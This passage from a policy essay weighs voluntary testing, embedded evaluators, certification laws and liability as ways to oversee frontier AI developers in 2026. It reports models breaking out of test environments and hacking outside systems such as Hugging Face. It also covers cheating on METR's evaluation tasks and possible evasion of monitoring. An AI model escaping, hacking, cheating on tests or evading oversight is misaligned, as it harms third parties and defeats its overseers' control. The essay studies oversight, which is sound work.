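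METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the claim that outsiders know less than developers, since METR acknowledged that such a test could not show whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring. But evaluators see this as a reason to give them more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, and concludes that testers need the same access as employees.

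Developers may also know about a danger and fail to act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly for "additional protections against self-confirmation."

Supporters of self-regulation also argue that rules fixed in law go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House AI task force report. Tests also go out of date quickly. Some of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so a law that named those tasks as the official test would already need amending. Companies can revise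 a voluntary standard at their next meeting. However, a law can require a test and let an agency choose the tasks, so this argument is stronger against detailed rules than against a general duty to test.

Many of the business groups told NTIA that auditors had no settled standards to apply. TechNet, a technology trade group, called mandatory independent audits premature. HRPA, a human resources association, wrote that "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for judging the fairness of AI systems did not yet exist. Testing of frontier models has the same problem. Under a hypothetical law barring the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed if METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, but failed if METR excluded them or counted them as successes.

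But standards may stay immature if nobody has to use them. NTIA concluded that requiring independent evaluations where warranted would encourage stronger methods. Protofect, another commenter, saw few incentives for companies to commission outside audits unless the law or their customers required them. In November 2026, OpenAI still said that no standards existed for embedded evaluations.

Trade groups also worry that mandatory audits could expose trade secrets. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to undergo audits by independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI companies. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice, who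 said that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. The audits would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Voluntary tests can also leak secrets, so the risk depends more on how auditors work than on whether the law requires the tests. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, suggested to NTIA that auditors should be able to ask only specific questions, without obtaining all the underlying data.

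The US Chamber of Commerce estimated the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". That would be a serious expense for a small business, but a $400,000 audit would cost a developer at the draft bill's revenue threshold 0.08% of its annual revenue. A delayed release could cost the developer far more than the audit.

### Where the companies differ

Developers gave NTIA different answers on whether testing should be voluntary. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters including pre-deployment testing, while Anthropic wanted mandatory pre-release adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

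Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, committed the company to testing its models and deploying only those that passed. The company's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) nevertheless calls this kind of testing "insufficient" because it relies on "self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors". Anthropic expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement for widely deploying AI models.

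It proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run fast, automated tests, designed to err towards false alarms rather than miss a danger. If those found a possible problem, a slower and more thorough test would follow, probably led by human experts. Beforehand, companies would do practice runs to check that the tests worked and that outsiders could validate them. The law would require only a small set of tests, and only for the largest systems. These would cover cases where companies had poor incentives to govern themselves and the gain in public safety outweighed the burden.

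Anthropic shared some of the business groups' concerns. It warned that regulations are hard to remove once passed, and that tests which are accurate but hard to administer would favour companies with more resources. But it saw a similar danger in rules written by industry, because groups of companies might choose expensive methods that large companies can afford more easily. On this view, self-regulation could protect established developers from newcomers without making anyone safer.

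By 2026 all the main American developers accepted some outside scrutiny, and the disagreement was over what should come next. Dario Amodei called the September accord only "a start" after signing it, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the signing itself as the achievement and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's remark fits his company's earlier call for legal requirements, while Zuckerberg's is compatible with more voluntary steps and no law.

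Many in the industry have lobbied for a federal statute that overrides state rules on AI, so that they do not have to comply with a different set in each state. The Obernolte–Trahan draft included a three-year ban on state regulation of model development, but it also included the audits that NetChoice objected to.

### The September 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 alongside Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text, including the four "layers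 of controls and audits" that each company promised to put in place.

The accord gave no dates, but the White House published deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By then the White House was naming SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI, which the accord had named. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

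| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
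| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines give companies a lot of leeway. A company can meet the deadline for outside auditors just by signing a contract, because the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. It must hire them a month before its minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal, so they may vary between companies. The board committee has only an aim, not a deadline, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

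The outside auditors would assess a company's controls, which is a wider task than testing a model. A good audit of that kind could have caught the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in. But a company could keep this promise and still release a new model that no outsider had tested. The four layers also don't require the company to hold back a model if an auditor finds a fault.

The fourth layer has a precedent at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, of the company's Safety and Security Committee, told a court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On other occasions its requests for more information had caused delays, and he reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but pointed out that little is known about when and why the committee acted. It also saw signs, including the events around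 the Hugging Face break-in, that the nonprofit may not be exercising enough independent oversight.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text leaves room for a law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories committed to the four layers whether or not that happens.

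Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point to its speed. If the companies meet the first deadline, all six will have hired an outside auditor within about three months of signing. Congress, meanwhile, was deadlocked over AI legislation.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have gone further and let outside evaluators work on their premises. In September, Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

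Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving outside evaluators internal access, starting with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish evidence and conclusions based on it, so Anthropic treats the need for secrecy as a reason for outside assessment. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

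OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

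The terms for three of the assessors show how the two companies' approaches differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past records |
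| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
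| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions.

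A company with the right to redact can still remove most of what a reader would need to check those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Even with heavy redactions, the report caused concern in the field about how close companies were to automating AI research.

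OpenAI's terms fall further short of "employee-like" access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says. Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

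Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees show outside researchers what the researchers are missing. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

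Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. If companies come to be judged mainly by industry-wide promises, each could use a weak one as an excuse to abandon a stronger promise of its own.

### Why a company might bind itself

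Companies may accept voluntary rules to avoid stricter laws. Anthropic warned in 2024 that a major accident would probably lead to "extreme, knee-jerk" regulation that was stifling and ineffective. Every developer has an interest in avoiding that, including those that think their own models are safe, because one company's accident could lead to a law that restricts the whole industry.

Voluntary rules can also reassure customers. Jensen Huang said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned", and the accord describes its four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence. A bank choosing between two coding assistants may prefer the one whose developer has an outside auditor. This works only if the bank can tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

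A company may also want its rivals to accept the same rules. In Gan's model, a company loses ground by waiting only if its rivals do not wait too. If they all promised to be cautious and kept that promise, each could therefore lose much less ground. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" because they could show each company whether its rivals were keeping their commitments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can do this job, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

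### A promise that costs more to keep

The main objection to voluntary rules is that companies have the most reason to break them when they matter most. A company can easily keep a promise to test a model when the launch is months away. But if a tester finds a serious fault just as a rival is about to release a model, the company could lose its lead by keeping the promise, and would face no penalty for breaking it.

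Supporters can reply that the threat of law acts as the penalty. A company that breaks its promise makes a law more likely, and the law may be worse for it than the promise. In a simple version of this argument, the company keeps its promise if

Δ × L + R > V

Here Δ is how much breaking the promise raises the chance of a law, L is what that law would cost the company, and R is what the company would lose if customers, staff or investors turned away. V is the net cost of keeping the promise.

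In the earlier example, the test and the delay cost $20.5 million, and the chance of averting harm was worth $2.5 million to the developer, so V is $18 million. Suppose that a law would cost the company $300 million (another invented figure) and that R is zero. The threat works if breaking the promise raises the chance of a law by more than 6 percentage points. If a month's delay instead costs $165 million, as it would in Gan's model with a $10 billion prize, V rises to $163 million and the chance of a law has to rise by more than 54 points. One skipped test is unlikely to have such a large effect on Congress.

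| Situation | Net cost of keeping the promise | Rise in the chance of a law needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $18 million | 6 points |
| Law arrives after three years | $18 million | 9 points |
| Month's delay in a close race | $163 million | 54 points |
| Original example, six companies deciding together | $18 million | 1 point |

The second row assumes the company discounts future costs at 15% a year, which reduces the $300 million to about $197 million today. A company that expects the race to be over before Congress acts would give that cost even less weight.

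In the last row, the law would cost each of the six signatories $300 million, or $1.8 billion in all. As a group, they would want the promise kept even if breaking it raised the chance of a law by only slightly more than one percentage point. But each company counts only its own $300 million when deciding whether to break the promise, and the same free-rider problem discourages developers from paying for tests. The signatories therefore have a reason to punish a member that breaks its promise, but the accord gives them no means to do so.

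The threat also depends on what outsiders can see and publish, because people can't react to a breach they don't know about. Δ and R would both rise if an assessor could report that a company had skipped a promised test, but they might stay close to zero if the company could redact that finding. Terms that let an assessor disclose what the company withheld preserve some of the pressure, because customers and legislators can draw their own conclusions from a refusal.

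The threat of federal regulation was weak in late 2026. Trump had told the companies to police themselves and, Duball reports, continued to oppose federal legislation. States were more active. Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models. If the industry won a ban on state rules without accepting federal audits in return, it would remove much of the threat that is supposed to make its promises credible.

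Passing a law would not automatically solve the problem. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would fine a developer $1 million per violation, about a twentieth of what the test and delay cost in the original example. A company could choose to break such a law and pay the fine, unless the fines added up or the publicity hurt it.

The threat also affects companies differently. A developer that already pays for careful tests might gain from a law that made its rivals do the same, so its L could be negative and it would have a commercial reason to support the law. A less careful rival would have a reason to sign a voluntary accord in the hope of avoiding the law.

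## The case for voluntary certification with legal or commercial rewards

A developer that keeps its safety promises has trouble proving it to buyers, and a less careful rival can make the same claims while spending less. A certificate could set the careful developer apart. Supporters of voluntary certification would leave the choice to companies, and they expect companies to seek testing because a certificate would win them customers, cut their insurance costs or help them in court.

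### What a certificate is worth

Brundage and colleagues list several groups that might reward an audited developer. Business customers could rely on one shared assessment, which would help most of those that lack the expertise to test a frontier model themselves. Public agencies could favour audited suppliers. Insurers, some of which now exclude harm from AI altogether, could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. A business accused of negligence could show in court that it had relied on a recognised independent assessment. This evidence would be useful because nobody yet knows what courts will regard as reasonable care in using frontier AI.

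These rewards help careful developers only if careless ones tend to fail the assessment. Suppose that both kinds of developer face the same net cost K of going through it, and that a certificate is worth W to whoever gets one. If a careful developer passes with probability a and a careless one with probability b, only the careful one has a reason to apply when

a × W > K > b × W

In the earlier example, K is the $18 million net cost of the test and the delay. If careful developers pass 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, only careful developers will apply when the certificate is worth between $20 million and $60 million. Nobody applies if it is worth less, and if it is worth more, careless developers apply too and some pass. If careless developers passed 80% of the time, the range would shrink to between $20 million and $22.5 million. A valuable reward therefore requires a demanding test,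 especially if the reward is protection from lawsuits, which could be worth far more than a few extra sales.

### Public goals and private verifiers

Most proposals for such a system derive from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets". Under her plan, AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds accountable for safety. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, supports a version that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Under this legislation, the government chooses safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify developers against them.

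The argument for this division of labour starts from the business groups' complaints that governments lack expertise and that fixed rules go out of date. A private verifier could replace a test as soon as models learned to cheat on it, and competition would push it to improve its methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Hadfield's plan and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would make this structure compulsory, while California and Connecticut have made it voluntary.

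The government would still have to know which verifiers deserve a licence. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this brings back the original problem. A public body able to check the verifiers' technical judgements would need much of the expertise that governments supposedly lack, and a government with that expertise would have less reason to rely on private verifiers.

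Fathom's answer is to judge verifiers by results and revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. That could work for frequent harms such as faulty code, but results are weak evidence of how well a verifier guards against rare disasters. In the earlier example, the odds of disaster were 4% for an untested model and 3% for a tested one. Across 20 models, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 56% without testing and 46% with it. A regulator that looked only at results could hardly distinguish a useful verifier from a worthless one. It would have to examine the verifier's methods, which requires technical staff.

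### Legal rewards in California and Connecticut

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, sponsored by Fathom. Its standards would have been voluntary, but McNerney's office promised "certain legal protections" to developers that met them.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows how far the bill's legal protections went. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given developers a complete defence, known as an affirmative defence, to claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The defence also covered businesses that used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company puts certified driving software into its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems, and one of its vehicles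 kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable.

The committee noted that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers. In response to criticism, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless someone produced contrary evidence. The committee passed the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). BillTrack50 records that the bill stalled in committee on 23 May 2025.

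The bill returned in 2026 in a different form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June version, which would have created a state commission to publish two kinds of standard, one for compliance with existing law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The legislature dropped the commission and both kinds of standard before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

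The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no shield. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose IVO status. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

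That may add little to what developers already had. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the 2025 bill, told the Senate committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful safety standards. The wording also refers to an audit a company has undergone, whatever the result, so a plaintiff could presumably use an unfavourable one against the developer.

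Connecticut offers a more definite reward within narrower limits. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 and may approve up to five IVOs. A developer can use verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for the harms the state has approved that IVO to check. The developer cannot use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. The act does not specify how much weight courts should give it.

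| Law or bill | What certification earns in court | How a developer loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A complete defence to injury and damage claims | Intentional misconduct, or no valid certificate when the injury happens |
| SB 813, amendments of April 2025 | A presumption that the developer took due care | Evidence to the contrary, or no valid certificate when the injury happens |
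| SB 813, as signed in 2026 | The court treats the audit as relevant | No specific rule |
| Connecticut's pilot | Evidence in private suits over harms the IVO checks for | Reckless or wilful conduct, misleading the IVO, or ignoring a correction it required |

Connecticut also departs from Hadfield's plan by having each applicant propose its own goals, including a definition of acceptable risk, measures and targets. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use. The state can remove an IVO if its methods were materially deficient and a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verification was supposed to prevent.

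The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, only 15 months after it begins. Few lawsuits are likely to reach a verdict by then, so the evaluation may show how many developers applied but not how much verification helped them in court. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study the idea.

### What a shield rewards

Weil objects that liability shields narrow developers' incentives. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than it saves, while one offered a shield has a reason to do only what earns it. The Senate committee feared a "check-the-box" approach in which certified developers would stop looking for new dangers. It also noted that businesses using a certified product would have a reason not to examine it too closely, because knowing about a danger might count as intentional misconduct and cost them their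 protection.

The earlier example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the 5% of the harm that the developer bears consists entirely of damages, and the developer can get a certificate by running the test. The test lowers its expected damages from $20 million to $15 million, and a complete shield from liability would lower them to zero. In the table, a further safeguard would cut the chance of harm from 3% to 2%, and all values are discounted to the present at the developer's 15% rate.

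| Effect of the certificate on damages | Value to the developer of the test and certificate | Value to the developer of a further safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Cuts them by a tenth | $3.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Cuts them by half | $6.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Removes them | $9.9 million | Nothing |

If the further safeguard cost $1 million, the developer would buy it in every case except the last. It would decline it there even though the safeguard would be worth about $86 million to society. Even the complete shield would not cover the $20.5 million cost of the test and the delay, so customers or insurers would have to supply the other $10.6 million. A developer that bore just over 10% of the harm would seek the certificate for the shield alone. But a shield cannot be worth more to a developer than the damages the developer would otherwise expect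 to pay, so it attracts developers most where the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to be careful.

Supporters reply that a certification system can't improve safety if nobody joins it. Fathom calls the help that Connecticut offers in court "a meaningful market incentive for voluntary participation". A group of academics and civil society experts similarly argued that the original SB 813 would promote trust and "legal and regulatory clarity" and encourage companies to meet the latest safety requirements.

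This reply depends on what developers would do without a shield. Suppose a complete shield and a large reward from customers together persuade the developer in the example to run the test, which lowers the chance of disaster to 3%. Without the shield, the developer might skip the test but buy the $1 million safeguard, which would also lower the chance to 3% if it worked equally well on an untested model. The shield would then have led the developer to take a more expensive precaution without reducing the risk any further. It would reduce risk only if the developer would otherwise have done less, or if the standard also required the safeguard. The Senate committee doubted that any certification process could anticipate all the risks of systems that keep changing.

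Connecticut's conditions address part of Weil's objection. A developer that ignores a required correction loses the evidence when that evidence would help it most, and the attorney general can still sue as if the certificate did not exist. But these conditions also weaken the reward, which may attract fewer companies.

The lobbying over SB 813 gives only weak support to the idea that legal protection is what attracts companies to certification. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, all opposed the bill in April 2025, when it still offered near-total immunity. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and both it and TechNet objected that industry would have too little say. These objections suggest that companies want to know in advance what a certificate requires, as well as what they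 would gain from it. But OpenAI backed the bill in 2026, when it no longer offered this protection. Lehane announced the support in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which also called for mandatory national rules. Endorsing a voluntary framework commits a company to almost nothing, so OpenAI's support does not show that it would pay for a certificate.

### What an auditor can vouch for

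Buyers and courts also need to know how much checking a certificate represents. Financial auditing has long had an "expectations gap" because the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. To avoid the same confusion with AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors seeing more and taking less on trust at each higher level.

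| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and differences between written policy and practice |
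| 2, moderate | Months | Some internal quantities from several models, samples of training records, records of decisions, and staff from different teams | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, and secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, all relevant staff and decisions, and continuous monitoring data | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
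| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

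METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was closest to level 1. A certificate based on it could have accurately described everything METR saw and still have given no warning of the Hugging Face break-in a month later. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for mistakes such as judging a whole company from a test of one part. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may behave differently once it has tools and can work through many steps. A company may also protect its public product well but leave its training systems exposed.

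Certificates also go out of date, because an audit can become misleading within days if a developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it makes changes that mean it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products far more often, and auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

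Certifying the company instead of each model would remove much of the cost of waiting. An auditor could review a developer's security, monitoring and decisions throughout the year without delaying a launch. Suppose a $1 million audit at level 2 had the same 1% chance of averting the disaster as the test in the example. If it delayed nothing, it would be worth $2.5 million to the developer, more than its price, even without a reward from courts or customers. However, a company-wide certificate may provide little information about a new model released between reviews. SB 813, as amended in 2025, and Connecticut's pilot both provide for certifying models.

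The best-known existing certificate covers how a company manages AI. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, which covers the company's AI policies, its division of responsibilities and how it assesses and reviews risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. The standard does not limit what a model may be able to do, so a company can qualify without proving that its model could not help with a cyberattack.

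AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines checks on a company's controls with tests of how its agent behaves. Brundage and colleagues cite the Underwriting Company's work as an example of how insurers could distinguish between audited and unaudited models. The standard is closer to a certificate that a business might want when buying a customer-service agent than to an audit of a frontier developer.

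Trade groups would prefer certification to build on international standards. TechNet urged California to use the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and BSA, which represents software companies, warned that SB 813 could lead the state away from such standards. With a common standard, companies would not need a different certificate in every state. However, if that standard covered only how a company is managed, buyers could wrongly take a certificate as evidence that the company's models are safe. The final version of SB 813 tells the state agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

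California is also trying to make auditors easier to find. Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. It sets up a state registry of AI auditors with requirements for independence and transparency. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that businesses would have a better idea of which assessors to turn to. She expects the two laws to be a first step towards a system with more "required or expected audits".

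### The example of Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Brundage and colleagues cite UL as evidence that companies will voluntarily pay for certification if people avoid uncertified products.

UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Electricity was new and dangerous, and fire insurers backed the laboratory because they lost money when buildings burned down. Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to these insurers, and he cites this history as a reason to put insurers in charge of checking AI. An IVO that developers choose and pay has no comparable stake in being right, and he expects it to face pressure to be lenient.

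Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, and Weil accepts that the arrangement still works. He thinks it works because people who buy a toaster are among those most likely to suffer if it catches fire, so buyers want the mark and manufacturers want an honest test behind it. With frontier AI, however, much of the danger falls on third parties, as it did on Hugging Face.

This limits what ordinary buyers can achieve, but they still have some influence. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model could use a certificate to find out which chatbot made the fewest costly mistakes. A voluntary certificate shaped by such customers would tend to cover reliability, privacy and security before it covered catastrophic misuse.

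Companies may also have reason to care about certification because one company's failure can damage trust in its whole industry. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread to companies that had done nothing wrong and lasted for years. If an AI disaster caused a similar reaction, every developer would have an interest in how careful its rivals were. But the free-rider problem remains, because the least careful developers can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that partial participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to the industry's weakest companies.

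Unlike most customers, governments are also responsible for protecting the public. A public agency buying an AI system could therefore insist on a certificate that covers biological weapons or loss of control, even if neither risk affects its own use of the system. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. In the earlier example, a developer with a 90% chance of passing would go through the assessment if the certificate gave it access to government contracts that would bring in more than $20 million in profit.

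Public purchasers also have to accept delays and higher costs. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 892, which would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted a purchasing standard for them. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that parts of the bill would disrupt and delay existing technology projects and raise their costs.

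## The case for liability and compulsory insurance

Supporters of liability would let developers decide how to test their models but make them pay for the harm those models cause. A developer that expected to pay for all of that harm would buy any test that reduced its expected damages by more than the test cost. The government would not have to choose the test or keep a standard up to date. But a company has little reason to worry about damages that it may never have to pay or could never afford. Some supporters would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, so that they pay premiums for future harm while they are still deciding what to release.

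### Four considerations

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether society should control a risk mainly through liability or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation where companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because they can choose precautions the regulator would not have thought of. AI developers usually know their own models best, which mostly favours liability, but their knowledge has gaps. OpenAI says it learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Developers also lack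 governments' secret information about weapons.

Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation over liability, at least for the largest harms. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay only about 0.6% of that $16 trillion, though it could pay in full for most ordinary harms, such as a break-in at another company.

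The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Chatbot conversations leave a record, so a bereaved family can often show what the chatbot told the user, while a cyberattack is much harder to trace to a model. When each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, a state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts and lawyers cost money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator also has to check companies that never cause an accident. But there are few frontier developers to check. If six companies each released five models a year, and every model needed a level 1 audit at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range, the audits would cost $18 million a year. That is slightly less than the cost of a single delayed release in the earlier example.

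Shavell thought society broadly follows these considerations in practice. It leaves typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI falls into both groups, because bad advice from a customer-service agent is a typical accident, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a serious hazard to health.

### Weil's proposal

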